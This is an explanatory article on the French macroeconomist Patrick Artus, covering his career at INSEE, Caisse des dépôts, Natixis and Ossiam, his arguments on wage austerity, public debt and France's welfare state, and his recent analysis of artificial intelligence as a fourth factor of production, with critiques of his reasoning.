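# Patrick Artus: his career, his economic arguments and his views on artificial intelligence

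## Who is Patrick Artus, and what posts has he held?

Patrick Artus is a French macroeconomist. He led economic research at the investment bank Natixis and its predecessors for about twenty years, and now advises Ossiam, an asset manager in the same banking group. LibraryThing's reader-edited author page gives his birth as 14 October 1951 in Lille. The oil company Total, on whose board he sat, listed him as 67 in March 2019, which is consistent with that date.

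Artus reaches more people outside the profession than most French economists do. The journalist Renaud Lambert reported in *Economical with the truth* (Le Monde diplomatique, March 2012) that the daily Le Monde quoted Artus in 147 articles between September 2008 and the end of 2011. The essayists Jacques Attali and Alain Minc appeared in 132 and 118 articles, and the left-wing economists Jean Gadrey and Frédéric Lordon in five and four. Lambert found similar ratios in Libération and Le Figaro.

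The volume of his output probably explains part of this. Lambert put Artus's average at five pieces a day in Flash Economie, the series of short research notes that Artus edited at Natixis. The numbering of the series fits that figure. *Les compétences des entrepreneurs en France sont-elles un problème* (Artus, 2018), dated 4 October, is number 1,127 for the year, or between five and six notes for every weekday. The pace later slowed, and by 6 May 2024 the count for the year was 212, a little over two per weekday. Some of the notes reached readers well beyond the bank's clients. The École normale supérieure de Lyon, for instance, hosts *Refaire la macroéconomie avec les prix des actifs* (Artus, 2020) on its website for economics teachers. Artus also writes books for general readers and press columns.

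### Training and early posts

Artus holds degrees from three selective Paris-area schools. École Polytechnique is the state engineering school that educates many of France's senior civil servants and industrial managers. ENSAE trains statisticians and economists, many of them for the state. The Institut d'études politiques de Paris, usually called Sciences Po, teaches politics, law and economics. LibraryThing lists 1970 for Polytechnique, probably the year he entered, and 1975 for the other two.

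His first job, from 1975, was at INSEE, the national statistics institute, which compiles France's national accounts and price indices. Ipsos' *Patrick Artus* (2024), a biography from the polling company where he is a director, says he worked at INSEE on forecasting and modelling, building systems of equations to project output, prices and employment. TradeTech FX's *Patrick Artus*, published by a conference organiser, places the same work at the Ministry of Finance. The two are compatible, since INSEE is a directorate of that ministry.

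In 1980 he moved to the OECD's economics department, which compares and forecasts the economies of the organisation's mostly rich member countries. Two years later he became director of studies at ENSAE, his old school, and took charge of a research seminar at Paris-Dauphine, a university specialising in economics and management. According to Ipsos' *Patrick Artus* (2022), an earlier version of the company's biography, he stayed at ENSAE until 1985 and then became scientific adviser to the research department of the Banque de France, the central bank. TradeTech FX also dates the central bank post to 1985. He thus spent roughly the first ten years of his career entirely in public institutions, mostly doing technical economics.

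### From Caisse des dépôts to Natixis and Ossiam

Artus was head of economic and financial studies at Caisse des dépôts from 1988 to 1998, according to LibraryThing. Most short biographies omit this decade and go straight from the Banque de France to Natixis. Caisse des dépôts is a state-owned financial institution that manages regulated savings and invests them for the long term, notably in social housing. The catalogue in RePEc's *Contact information of Caisse des Depots et Consignations* lists papers he published in the institution's research series in 1992, on the price of oil, inflation as a way out of a crisis and savers' preference for risk-free deposits. In 1996 the magazine Le Nouvel Economiste named him economist of the year, according to The Globalist's *Patrick Artus*.

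LibraryThing then lists him at "Natixis" from 1998, but no company of that name existed before 2006. Caisse des dépôts had placed its capital-markets business in a subsidiary, which took the name CDC IXIS. The Caisse d'Epargne savings banks took over CDC IXIS in 2004. Two years later, they and the Banque Populaire cooperative banks combined their investment banks, Ixis and Natexis, to form Natixis. Artus's research post moved with the business, and his biographers have since used the name Natixis for the whole period. He was still publishing in the Caisse des dépôts series after the supposed move, including *Speculateurs, investisseurs et attaques speculatives* (Artus, 1999), which dealt with speculative attacks on currencies. Most likely, he took charge in 1998 of research for the part of the business that ended up in Natixis, but the exact date is uncertain.

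His title at Natixis is easier to follow in dated documents than in biographies. He testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into financial speculation on 17 November 2010, and the official record, Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Patrick Artus* (2010), lists him as director of research and economic studies. CESE's *Audition de Patrick Artus* (2019), published that January by France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory assembly, uses nearly the same title. By 12 October 2020 he was signing as chief economist, on the slides of Artus (2020), *Discussion L. Arrondel, J. Coffinet « Preparing for the Tax Reform »*. Polytechnique Insights, his old school's online magazine, also dates the change to 2020.

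Lambert, however, was already calling him chief economist in 2012. Around 2014, Le Cercle des économistes, an association of French economists to which he belongs, also used that title in its biography, *Patrick Artus*. The confusion probably comes from translation, since English speakers tend to call the head of a bank's economic research its chief economist. According to Ipsos, he had sat on the executive committee of Natixis since May 2013, so he was already in senior management when he received the new title.

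Artus then stepped down from chief economist to economic adviser at Natixis. The Cercle still listed him as chief economist in 2021, but he was an adviser by 6 April 2022, when he presented Artus (2022), *Qui doit porter le risque économique*, at a conference. A biography that Ipsos posted two months later still gave his old title and was evidently out of date.

His move to Ossiam is harder to date. Natixis was still publishing his notes on 6 May 2024, among them Artus (2024), *Pourquoi nous ne croyons pas à un recul de l'inflation*. Speaker biographies for the Rencontres économiques, the Cercle's annual conference, suggest that he moved between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 biography lists him at Natixis, and Le Cercle des économistes' *Patrick Artus* for 2025 lists him at Ossiam. By August 2025 he was signing notes in his new post. Some pages were out of date. TradeTech FX billed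 him as a Natixis adviser for an event in September 2025, and the Cercle's own members' page, *Patrick Artus*, still listed him at Natixis in August 2026. Documents that he signed and dated himself are more reliable, such as Artus and Gravet (2026), *Six questions concernant les perspectives économiques et les perspectives de marché*, dated 13 January, which he signed as senior economic adviser at Ossiam. His co-signatory, the research assistant Isabelle Gravet, also wrote a book on the euro crisis with him in 2012.

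When Artus moved from Natixis to Ossiam, he stayed within Groupe BPCE but went from its investment bank to its fund-management side. Ossiam is a subsidiary of Natixis Investment Managers, which runs investment funds through affiliated firms. Groupe BPCE's *Julien Negre new CEO of Natixis Interepargne* explains that Natixis Investment Managers is part of BPCE, the second-largest banking group in France, whose retail networks are Banque Populaire and Caisse d'Epargne.

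The available evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that Artus has gone from employee to outside consultant within the group. In 2018 he had an ordinary Natixis e-mail address. By 2024 the address carried the suffix "ext", as his Ossiam address does now, and the charts in his January 2026 note credit "Patrick Artus Conseil".

### Teaching, public advice and company boards

Artus taught alongside these jobs for most of his career. LibraryThing lists him as a professor at École Polytechnique from 1996 to 2011, and the parliamentary record of November 2010 lists him as a professor there and at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne. It is unclear when he started at Paris 1, because LibraryThing gives 1982, a year that other biographies associate with the Dauphine seminar. By 2021 he was at the Paris School of Economics, a research centre and graduate school, and he was still a professor there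 in 2025. He has also taught at ENSAE, at the civil engineering school Ponts et Chaussées, at HEC Lausanne in Switzerland and at a French college for senior defence staff.

Governments and regulators also sought his advice. For many years he was a member of the Conseil d'analyse économique, a panel of economists that writes reports for the prime minister. He was a member in November 2010 and had left by 2024, but the exact years he joined and left are uncertain.

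Artus has served on the scientific council through which the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), France's financial markets regulator, brings in outside researchers. Lambert named him among the AMF's advisers in 2012, and he was still on the council in 2025. His slides from a council meeting in October 2020 discuss a study by the economists Arrondel and Coffinet of a 2018 tax reform, which abolished the general wealth tax and set a flat 30% tax on investment income. They found that the reform affected the value of the shares households held, but not whether they held any. Artus asked whether long-term interest rates, rather than the reform, might explain the effect on value.

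Artus has also been a director of two companies, Total (now TotalEnergies) and Ipsos. He joined Total's board in 2009. Total's *Excerpt of the pages and sections of the 2018 Registration Document* lists him as the owner of 1,000 of the company's shares and as a member of two committees, one for audit and one for strategy and social responsibility. It classes every member of the audit committee as independent of the company. His term ran until 2021, which matches the twelve years mentioned in later biographies. He was a director of Ipsos, a listed market research and opinion polling company, by about 2014. He sat on its audit committee in 2022 and on its strategy committee by October 2024.

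Lambert cited average pay of €35,000 a year for directors of companies in the CAC 40, the index of France's largest listed firms, and half that at other listed companies. These averages date from around 2012 and are not Artus's own fees.

Lambert complained that the French press presented economists with ties to finance as neutral experts. He pointed to the American Economic Association, which had just begun to require authors in its journals to declare significant payments from interested parties. Artus replied that the idea "makes sense in the US and the UK" but hardly applied to the eurozone, where few economists had links to the financial industry. This does not really answer the complaint, because a disclosure rule is meant to let readers judge each economist individually, however few have such links.

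Lambert's evidence is also stronger on Artus's prominence than on any bias. Lambert quotes Artus as saying in the weekly Challenges of 28 August 2008, less than three weeks before Lehman Brothers failed, that "the subprime crisis is behind us." The forecast was badly wrong, but that does not show that his bank salary led him to make it. His main interest, his job at Natixis, was also public, since he appeared before parliament, the CESE and the AMF under his Natixis title. His Total directorship was public too, but newspaper readers were probably less likely to know of it.

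### Two measures to know before reading him

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Artus tends to use the hourly measure, and much of his forecasting starts from it, because an economy can grow only if people work more or produce more per hour. The January 2026 note is typical. Hourly productivity in the euro area had stopped rising in early 2025 and the working-age population was shrinking. Growth therefore depended on the employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job, which was rising by about 0.45 percentage points a year. With roughly 70% of that population in work, this adds about 0.65% to output. Artus and Gravet concluded that growth in 2026 could not exceed 0.7%, well below the 1.2% that the European Commission and the European Central Bank expected.

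The wage share is the part of output that goes to employees. The numerator is total pay, including social contributions, and the denominator is value added, meaning sales minus the cost of the goods and services that firms buy in. Dividing both by the number of workers gives a more useful form:

wage share = average pay per worker ÷ labour productivity per worker

The share therefore falls whenever productivity grows faster than pay, even if pay is rising. Artus told the parliamentary inquiry in 2010 that firms which had to finance their own investment were keeping productivity gains instead of passing them on to staff. He saw this pattern in Japan and Germany over the previous fifteen years and feared that other countries would follow.

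Suppose a company has 100 employees and a value added of €10 million a year, so labour productivity is €100,000 per worker. If average pay is €60,000, the wage share is 60%. If new equipment then raises productivity by 10%, to €110,000, and pay rises by 3%, to €61,800, every employee earns more but the wage share drops to about 56%. To keep it at 60%, the company would have to raise average pay to €66,000.

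## What has he argued in his books and columns?

Artus makes two main arguments in his books. The first is that shareholders in rich countries demand returns so high that they hold down wages and investment, and that governments and central banks have compensated with debt and newly created money. The second is that France struggles to pay for its welfare state because too few people work and their productivity has stalled.

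He wrote most of these books with Marie-Paule Virard, an economic journalist. Their publisher, Odile Jacob, says the books use a limited number of figures and keep diagrams for technical points. Artus's research notes have a chart for almost every claim, so Virard probably shapes much of the books' prose. *Comment nous avons ruiné nos enfants* ("How We Ruined Our Children", 2006) opens with an impoverished France in 2030, where income per head has fallen to 60% of Germany's and the country makes more perfume and Camembert than high-technology goods. Artus and Virard call this a catastrophe scenario and admit that the book's title is deliberately provocative.

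### Why high returns might hold down wages

The first argument is that shareholders are still rewarded for bearing risk, even though employees now bear much of it. In a 2018 Confrontations Europe interview, *Plaidoyer en faveur d'un capitalisme européen*, Artus put the return on capital in OECD countries at 12% a year, while states were borrowing at 1%. Investors normally earn more than the safe rate because they bear risk. In the traditional arrangement, workers accept a fairly low but stable wage, and shareholders absorb the losses in a recession. Flexible contracts and working hours have since moved part of that risk to employees.

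A high required return can lead a company to hold down pay. The company in the wage-share example has value added of €10 million and a pay bill of €6 million. Suppose its shareholders have invested €20 million and earn 8% on it, or €1.6 million. If they now demand 12%, profit has to rise to €2.4 million. Unless sales or productivity grow fast enough, the company has to cut costs by €0.8 million, and taking it all from pay would mean a 13% pay cut. A company can get the same result less visibly by keeping raises below productivity growth for several years.

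The company also has other ways to reach the required return. In the Natixis note *C'est quoi la “financiarisation” de l'économie ?*, Artus (2020) links high required returns to offshoring, the growing dominance of a few large firms, and corporate debt. Debt helps because the target applies only to the shareholders' own money. If lenders supply half of the €20 million at 2% interest, the same €1.6 million leaves €1.4 million for shareholders, a 14% return on their €10 million, without any pay cuts. High required returns therefore lower wages only if employees are too weak to resist.

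Artus's explanation allows for this. Melchior's *Note de lecture : 40 ans d'austérité salariale* (2020), a summary on a website for economics teachers, lists shareholder demands as one of several causes in the book Artus wrote alone that year, "40 Years of Wage Austerity". Union membership fell, and policymakers took up Milton Friedman's criticism of unions as monopolies. Free trade pushed firms to compete on labour costs, and central banks made price stability their priority. Later, large employers came to dominate some local labour markets, and many of the new jobs were in low-paid services.

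Investment also suffers, because a company whose owners want a 12% return will turn down a project that would return 8%, even if it could borrow at 2%. In *Le capitalisme est en train de s'autodétruire* ("Capitalism Is Destroying Itself"), Artus and Virard (2007) described companies that earned record profits but did not invest them. They blamed large investors for demanding exorbitant results, and called for new rules for fund managers and regulators.

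### From low wages to cheap money and public debt

Artus uses "wage austerity" to mean a long period in which pay rises more slowly than productivity. Modest raises keep firms' costs and inflation low, so central banks can hold interest rates down without missing their inflation targets. Low rates make public debt cheap, so governments run larger deficits and support household incomes through transfers. This loose monetary and fiscal policy replaces some of the spending lost to weak pay.

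He calls the result "Japanisation". In Japan the purchasing power of wages had stagnated for twenty years, and public debt had reached 235% of GDP. He thinks voters tolerate the arrangement because few people lose in every way. A low-paid worker can borrow cheaply to buy a home, while a wealthy saver earns little interest but owns property that rises in value.

He argued that getting out is dangerous because, if pay starts to outpace productivity, inflation rises, central banks raise interest rates and heavily indebted states may become insolvent. He wanted central banks to raise rates very slowly and governments to make the sharing of productivity gains central to wage negotiations again.

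Artus thought interest rates were low because of loose monetary policy, which weak wages had made possible. He also considered the explanation that the world saved more than it wanted to invest. If that had been the main reason, rates would have stayed low even with higher wages, and the risk of a debt crisis would have been smaller.

Artus was right that the period of low interest rates could end abruptly. Inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, and the European Central Bank raised its deposit rate from −0.5% in July 2022 to 4% in September 2023. But energy prices and supply shortages were the main causes of inflation at first, and wages did not set off the change. The debt crisis he feared has not followed, and no large OECD country has defaulted.

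Artus and Virard took the argument further in their 2021 book "Capitalism's Last Chance", which Braquet summarises in *Note de lecture : La dernière chance du capitalisme*. They describe household debt, public debt and money creation as three crutches that keep the economy standing. The new money also raises asset prices, especially for housing, which makes it harder for young people to buy a home.

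Artus and Virard's main remedy is to give employees shares in companies, because they think these shareholders would accept lower returns. They also want a "modern ordoliberalism" for Europe. Ordoliberalism is a German school of thought that favours competitive markets under strict state rules, and their version adds strong social protection and a higher price on carbon dioxide. In a passage reprinted by the Uruguayan newspaper La Mañana, they accept that consumers would pay higher prices as a result and ask for an explicit public choice on the matter.

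Employee ownership fits poorly with Artus's complaint about risk, because a worker who owns shares in his employer can lose his job and his savings at the same time. A fund invested in many companies would reduce that danger but give staff less say in their own company.

### Does the argument apply to France?

According to Melchior's summary, real wages in the developed countries Artus studied rose by 23% between 1990 and 2019, while productivity rose by 49%. If both figures use the same price index, the wage share must have fallen by about 17%, for example from 65% to 54%. The choice of index matters because, when consumer prices rise faster than the price of output as a whole, wages adjusted for consumer prices appear to lag behind productivity even if employees keep the same share of output. Artus avoided this problem in his February 2020 note by adjusting wages with the GDP price, and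 still reported a shift away from employees.

Artus himself says that France is an exception to his wage-austerity thesis. Melchior reports that wages in France and Italy rose at about the same pace as productivity. Braquet attributes the French result partly to a minimum wage that is high relative to the median. The back cover of the 2020 book could easily suggest otherwise, because it lists France and Italy among the countries where populist parties campaigned to end wage austerity.

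He also argues that the French are discontented because house prices rose 60% more than wages between 1998 and 2019, energy became more expensive, and mid-level jobs gave way to a mix of highly skilled and low-paid ones.

In a 2022 book discussed in Braquet's *Note de lecture : Pour en finir avec le déclin*, Artus and Virard opposed a general wage rise in France. Since employees had not lost ground over the previous twenty years, they thought it would mainly feed inflation and take money that firms needed for investment. They wanted higher pay for low-wage workers in services such as home care, hotels and transport, which face little foreign competition. Customers would cover the cost through higher prices, and the state could then spend less on transfers.

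### French growth and the welfare state

The second group of books is about why France grows slowly. In *Les apprentis sorciers* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentices"), Artus and Virard (2013) blamed forty years of economic policy without vision, under presidents from Valéry Giscard d'Estaing to François Hollande. They also criticised the French for refusing to adapt to a changing world.

Two years later, in *Croissance zéro, comment éviter le chaos ?* ("Zero Growth: How to Avoid Chaos?"), Artus and Virard (2015) ruled out growth of 2% in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2023, according to the publisher's summary. INSEE's national accounts put French growth at about 1% in 2016, just over 2% in 2017, and below 2% in 2018 and 2023. The forecast was right for every year except 2017, but it was fairly safe, because France had rarely reached 2% since the 2008 crisis. The "zero growth" of the title did not occur,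 and the economy kept growing until the pandemic.

In *Quelle France en 2050 ?* ("What Will France Be in 2050?"), Artus and Virard (2024) listed six challenges, including an ageing population, the energy transition and competition for savings. Their two priorities were to raise France's weak productivity and to change the European Union's economic policy.

Their next book, *La France réinventée* ("France Reinvented"), came out on 15 October 2025. Artus and Virard (2025) argue that France can keep its welfare state if it escapes low growth, and they recommend borrowing ideas from the United States, northern Europe and Switzerland.

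Artus set out the arithmetic in a talk at a conference of the think tank Fondation Res Publica, published in *Le modèle social français a-t-il un avenir ?* (Bechtel, Artus and colleagues, 2026). He said France would have to cut its deficit by about €130 billion, or 4.5% of GDP, to stop public debt from rising relative to output. French spending on pensions and health exceeds the European level by about the same amount, so cutting it to that level looks like an obvious solution.

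Artus rejects this. He expects cuts on that scale to reduce growth and tax revenue, and he denies that French benefits are unusually generous. The average pension of people aged 65 to 75 equals 59% of the average pay of people aged 50 to 60, the same as the European Union average. France has 317 doctors per 100,000 people, against 428 in Germany. But the pension comparison covers only how much each pensioner receives, and the total cost also depends on how early people retire. By his own figures, only 42% of French people aged 60 to 64 have a job, against 60% in Germany.

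He would rather raise employment. In France 69% of people aged 15 to 64 have a job, against 78% in Germany. Matching the German rate would increase employment by 13%. He assumes that the new workers would be less productive than average, so output would rise by only 10%. The state would collect about half of the extra output, roughly 5% of GDP, which would nearly eliminate a deficit of 5.4%. He calculates that tax revenue would be higher by another 4% of GDP if productivity had also kept growing by 1% a year since 2018.

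The employment part of this calculation is stronger than the productivity part. More jobs bring in tax without automatically raising the cost of existing public services. Higher productivity usually raises pay across the economy, including for public employees, so the state would have to spend some of the extra revenue on their pay. Even the employment estimate is rough. Marie-Françoise Bechtel, who chaired the conference, cited an article in which Artus said that France would have a budget surplus of 1.5% of GDP if it had Germany's employment rate.

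Raising employment also takes time. Artus notes that France and Germany had the same employment rate in the early 2000s, so the gap took about two decades to open. As he and Virard did in 2006, he puts education first, because 19% of young people in the French labour force are unemployed and school results keep falling. He also favours Swedish-style pension rules that adjust the retirement age and benefits automatically.

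Artus defends the welfare state but does not favour expanding it now. In *Pourquoi des politiques redistributives massives peuvent être contreproductives s'il y a sous-investissement*, Artus and Gravet (2026) argue that a large increase in redistribution would harm countries that invest too little. In France, the richest fifth of people save 27% of their disposable income, while the poorest fifth spend 29% more than theirs. Moving income from rich to poor would therefore lower total saving and leave less to invest. It would also raise imports, since low-income households buy more cheap foreign goods. Artus and Gravet would raise investment first and redistribute more once it has increased incomes.

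Their evidence does not fully support this for the euro area. The saving rates are averages, so they do not show how much of an extra euro each group would spend. Artus and Gravet also find that imports have clearly outpaced domestic demand in the United States but not in the euro area, where they want to delay redistribution. The euro area already saves more than it invests and lends the difference abroad, so a shortage of savings is probably not holding investment back.

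In 2007, Artus and Virard complained that companies had plenty of profit but would not invest it. Artus now worries that households will save too little to finance investment. Both problems can exist at once, but they call for different policies. More saving does little good if shareholders still reject every project that returns less than 12%.

### Columns, hearings and research notes

Artus also writes for the press, often in Le Monde. Les Économistes atterrés (2023), a group of left-wing economists, cited his article in the issue of 19 and 20 February 2023 in a critical text on funded pensions, in which workers save for their own retirement. On 20 October 2025 he argued in the paper that wealth was growing much faster than output in France, Spain and the United States.

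The French communist group PRCommunistes responded that year that his argument about wealth didn't address how it was distributed. But he and Virard had made reducing wealth inequality one of their six priorities for France in 2022, so the criticism doesn't apply to his work as a whole.

The Swiss financial site Allnews also publishes his columns. In a column published on 3 November 2025, he predicted that cuts to apprenticeship subsidies and the suspension of France's pension reform would leave the country with zero growth. *La France se dirige vers une croissance nulle* ("France Is Heading for Zero Growth") makes a similar case and adds rising debt, weak research spending and increasing regulation. Artus had already warned that growth would stop in *Croissance zéro*, published ten years earlier.

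His 2019 hearing at the CESE was for an inquiry into France's social divisions. A separate CESE page, *Questions à Patrick ARTUS* (2019), presents questions put to him for the same inquiry.

Many of these arguments first appear in Flash Economie, or appear there in shorter form. A typical note has a question or a claim as its title, a summary on the first page, a series of charts with a few sentences on each, and a short conclusion. The August 2026 note on redistribution has ten charts and a table in four pages. The format makes the steps of an argument easy to follow, but it leaves little room for objections or statistical tests, and two lines that move together on a chart do not show that one causes the other.

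The series appears less often at Ossiam than it did at Natixis, averaging three notes a week between August and December 2025. *Pourquoi le ralentissement de la croissance ?* (Artus, 2025) was number 96, dated 5 August, and *Quelles actions acheter en raison du développement de l'intelligence artificielle ?* ("Which Shares to Buy Because of the Development of AI?") (Artus and Gravet, 2025) was number 150, dated 9 December.

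Ossiam labels these notes "marketing communication". The term comes from European Union rules on investment recommendations, which Better Regulation, a compliance service, reproduces. A recommendation counts as investment research only if the firm presents it as research, or as an objective or independent explanation, and if it would not amount to investment advice to a client. The firm must label any other recommendation as marketing and say that it did not follow the legal requirements meant to protect research independence. It must also say that no rule prevents dealing before publication, which means that, in principle, someone at the firm could buy a share and then publish a note recommending it.

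The label matters little for a note on redistribution, but it matters more for the December 2025 note on which shares to buy, because Ossiam makes its money by managing investments. It does not mean that the analysis is wrong or that anyone traded on it. Artus's Natixis notes carried a similar warning in 2020, so the label is not a sign that his standards changed when he joined Ossiam. Natixis also disclosed that it might hold or trade the securities its notes discussed.

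## What does he think AI does to growth and jobs?

Artus thinks AI raises growth mainly by leading economies to use more capital, energy and AI. He expects it to move jobs between sectors without reducing the total number. He took this position in September 2026, a year after describing AI as little more than a hope. His commentary on AI covers growth, employment, profits and share prices, and he does not appear to have published a view on AI safety or catastrophic risk.

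### Earlier work on computers and the internet

Artus dealt with similar questions during the internet boom. In the late 1990s, people used the term "new economy" for America's combination of fast growth and low inflation, which many economists attributed to computers. Artus and Évariste Lefeuvre, a colleague at Caisse des dépôts, wrote a chapter on inequality for Cohen and Debonneuil's *Nouvelle économie* (2000), a report by the Conseil d'analyse économique.

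Artus and Lefeuvre wanted to explain why the pay gap between skilled and unskilled Americans had widened since 1980, even though the supply of skilled workers was growing. One possible cause was competition from low-wage countries. US imports of manufactured goods from developing countries had risen from under $50 billion in 1979 to $415 billion in 1998. But demand had shifted towards skilled workers in all industries, including those with little foreign competition, so Artus and Lefeuvre gave more weight to technology. They argued that new equipment replaces unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones.

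They also pointed out a weakness in this explanation: economists tend to credit technology with whatever they cannot otherwise explain. They suspected the effect might be temporary, because new technology would raise the productivity and pay of less skilled workers too once it had spread to equipment throughout the economy.

A year later, in his short book *La nouvelle économie* (Artus, 2001), he rejected what the catalogue summary calls an idyllic and naive view of the new economy. He accepted that its effects on growth, jobs and productivity looked favourable, but he argued that the gains required a great deal of capital, which created a conflict between wages and profits. He also warned of greater inequality and financial imbalances.

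Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that the measured growth of inputs does not explain, became central in Artus and Cette (2004), *Productivité et croissance*, another report for the council. Artus wrote the half on policy. He wanted France to bring more unskilled and older people into work. He expected this to lower average productivity, but thought information technology could make up for it. He wrote that total factor productivity depended both on the size of the sector producing this technology and on how much of it the rest of the economy installed. He therefore expected new technology to raise total factor productivity, whereas in 2026 he argued that AI slows its growth.

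### A cautious hope in August 2025

In August 2025 Artus tried to explain why productivity had slowed since the 2008 financial crisis. He gave these average growth rates for output per worker, in per cent a year:

| Economy | 1991–2007 | 2010–2024 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.41 | 1.29 | 1.70 |
| Euro area | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| China | 9.69 | 6.45 | 5.42 |

Artus suggested three causes. The first is that research has become less effective. Developing a new drug, for example, takes more and more researchers and money, and very large firms spend part of their research budgets defending their market share. The second is a decline in adults' skills. By his figures, average scores in an OECD test fell from 258 to 253 in France and from 261 to 251 in the United States between 2016 and 2023. The third is that trade between rich and emerging countries no longer adds to growth,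 because world trade in goods has grown more slowly than world output since 2012.

The last two causes fit Europe better than the United States. American scores fell more than French ones, and imports stopped growing relative to GDP in both places, yet American productivity growth recovered after 2017. Something other than his three causes must have been helping the United States.

Artus saw AI and more trade in services as two ways for world growth to pick up again. He called AI's effects on productivity "still uncertain" and did not estimate their size.

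### AI as a fourth factor of production

Thirteen months later he was much more definite. Artus and Gravet (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle, un quatrième facteur de production*, treat AI as a factor of production alongside capital, labour and energy. They credit the idea to the US central banker Kevin Warsh, who suggested it at the annual Jackson Hole conference in Wyoming. Firms pay for AI by the token, a unit of text about four characters long, so the cost of AI to the economy is the total value of the tokens that users buy.

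Artus and Gravet first ask how much of the total cost of production will go to AI. They cite Warsh's estimate that Americans now use more than $100 billion worth of tokens a year, 500% more than a year earlier. The price of a token has been roughly stable, so nearly all the increase comes from greater use. They conclude that AI's share of costs will probably be large, although the price will depend on how much model producers compete.

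For now, token spending is a very small share of US GDP. Artus and Gravet put AI investment in the United States at $580 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Token spending of $100 billion is therefore about 0.3% of GDP. If it grew sixfold again, it would still be just under 2%. At the recent pace that would take only a year, but nobody knows how long such growth can last.

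The second question is whether AI complements the other factors or substitutes for them. Artus and Gravet consider it clearly complementary to capital and energy. They expect AI investment to reach 2.8% of American GDP in 2028. They also cite a forecast that data centres' electricity use will rise from 450 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 1,000 in 2030, or from 1.5% to 3.2% of world production.

French official statistics support the link with investment. According to INSEE's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), spending on computer equipment, software and data centres contributed 0.7 percentage points of the 2.2% growth in the United States in 2025, and about 0.1 points in France. These figures include all digital investment because the US accounts do not separate out AI spending.

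However, most of this evidence is about producing AI, while Artus and Gravet ask about using it. Cloud companies need chips, buildings and electricity to supply tokens. An insurer that buys those tokens to process claims may not need more equipment of its own, and might need less office space. AI complements capital in the insurer's business only if using more AI leads the insurer to want more capital.

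### Does AI lower total factor productivity growth?

Artus and Gravet's third conclusion is that AI reduces the growth of total factor productivity. They argue that AI makes capital, energy use and token use grow very quickly, while its effect on employment could go either way. If inputs grow faster, they account for more of the growth in output, which leaves less to attribute to total factor productivity.

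Economists calculate this with a method called growth accounting:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + (energy share × energy growth) + (AI share × AI growth) + total factor productivity growth

Each share is that input's part of total cost, and the four add up to one. The AI term follows from Artus and Gravet's figures. Token spending rose 500% to $100 billion, so it started at about $17 billion, or 0.05% of GDP. Multiplying that starting share by 500% gives a contribution of about 0.3 percentage points. Using the final share of 0.3% would give 1.5 points, which is far too much because spending rose by only $83 billion.

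Now suppose that output would grow by 2% a year without AI. Capital, labour and energy contribute 1.2 points of this and total factor productivity 0.8. AI then leads to extra investment and energy use that contribute 0.3 points, and the tokens contribute another 0.3. What happens next depends on how much output grows:

| Case | Capital, labour and energy | AI | Total factor productivity | Output growth |
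|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| AI with a small gain | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| AI with a large gain | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Small gain, but AI not counted as an input | 1.5 | – | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The extra inputs contribute 0.6 points to output growth in total. Total factor productivity growth falls only if output growth rises by less than that, so fast input growth alone does not show that it has fallen. Artus and Gravet also write that the additional inputs explain the additional GDP growth. If the inputs' contribution exactly equals the additional growth, total factor productivity growth does not change.

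The last row of the table shows that part of the fall depends on whether statisticians count AI as an input. Output and spending are the same as in the case with a small gain, but total factor productivity growth rises from 0.8 to 0.9 if they leave AI out and falls to 0.6 if they include it. This probably explains much of the contrast with 2004, when Artus counted only capital and labour as inputs.

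Using GDP as the measure of output creates a further problem, because GDP adds up value added, which excludes what firms buy from one another. When a bank spends $1 million on tokens, the purchase lowers the bank's value added and raises the AI company's sales by the same amount, just as if the bank had hired a law firm. GDP accounting nets out such purchases as intermediate inputs. The data centres and engineers behind the tokens are already counted in capital and labour, so adding tokens as a fourth factor counts the same resources twice. The method works better with gross output, which is total sales before subtracting purchases from other firms.

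Total factor productivity could still slow for a while before the gains from AI arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026), economists at the French Treasury explain that productivity may follow a J-curve. Firms first pay to retrain staff and reorganise work, which lowers productivity, and the gains come later. Cohen and Debonneuil reported a similar effect with computers, which raised productivity in American firms that had reorganised their work and lowered total factor productivity in those that had not. At the start of the 1990s the two groups were about equal in size, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. By the end of the decade nearly 80% of firms were benefiting.

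That would make the fall temporary. Artus's diagnosis from August 2025 also gives a reason to expect a lasting rise. If the main problem is that research yields fewer discoveries for the money, and AI makes researchers more effective, then technical progress should speed up. Firms that never paid for the AI would also benefit from the discoveries, and this gain would count as total factor productivity in growth accounting. Artus and Gravet do not consider this possibility.

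They have a stronger case for expecting labour productivity to grow faster, because a worker with more equipment and more AI can produce more per hour even if total factor productivity slows. They note that American output per hour has been accelerating since 2022. But AI can hardly explain the start of that acceleration, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. INSEE found that American investment in computer equipment and software was flat in 2023 and 2024 and took off only in 2025.

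### Does AI destroy jobs or move them?

Artus and Gravet think AI's effect on workers depends on the sector. They cite changes in American employment between June and August 2026. Information lost 37,000 jobs and finance lost 20,000, which they take as signs that AI is replacing workers there. Goods production gained 80,000 jobs and professional services gained 61,000, and they place these among the sectors where AI enriches people's work. Education and health gained 91,000, but Artus and Gravet think AI has little effect there because the work depends mainly on people. They expect larger losses in sectors where AI replaces workers and larger gains in those where it enriches their work, with no overall loss of jobs.

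The five figures add up to a gain of 175,000 jobs, but they cannot show what AI contributed. Interest rates, consumer demand and public spending also affect hiring, and interest rates and consumer demand can easily change employment in finance or construction within three months. The changes are also small. The 57,000 jobs lost in information and finance are less than 0.04% of the roughly 160 million American payroll jobs.

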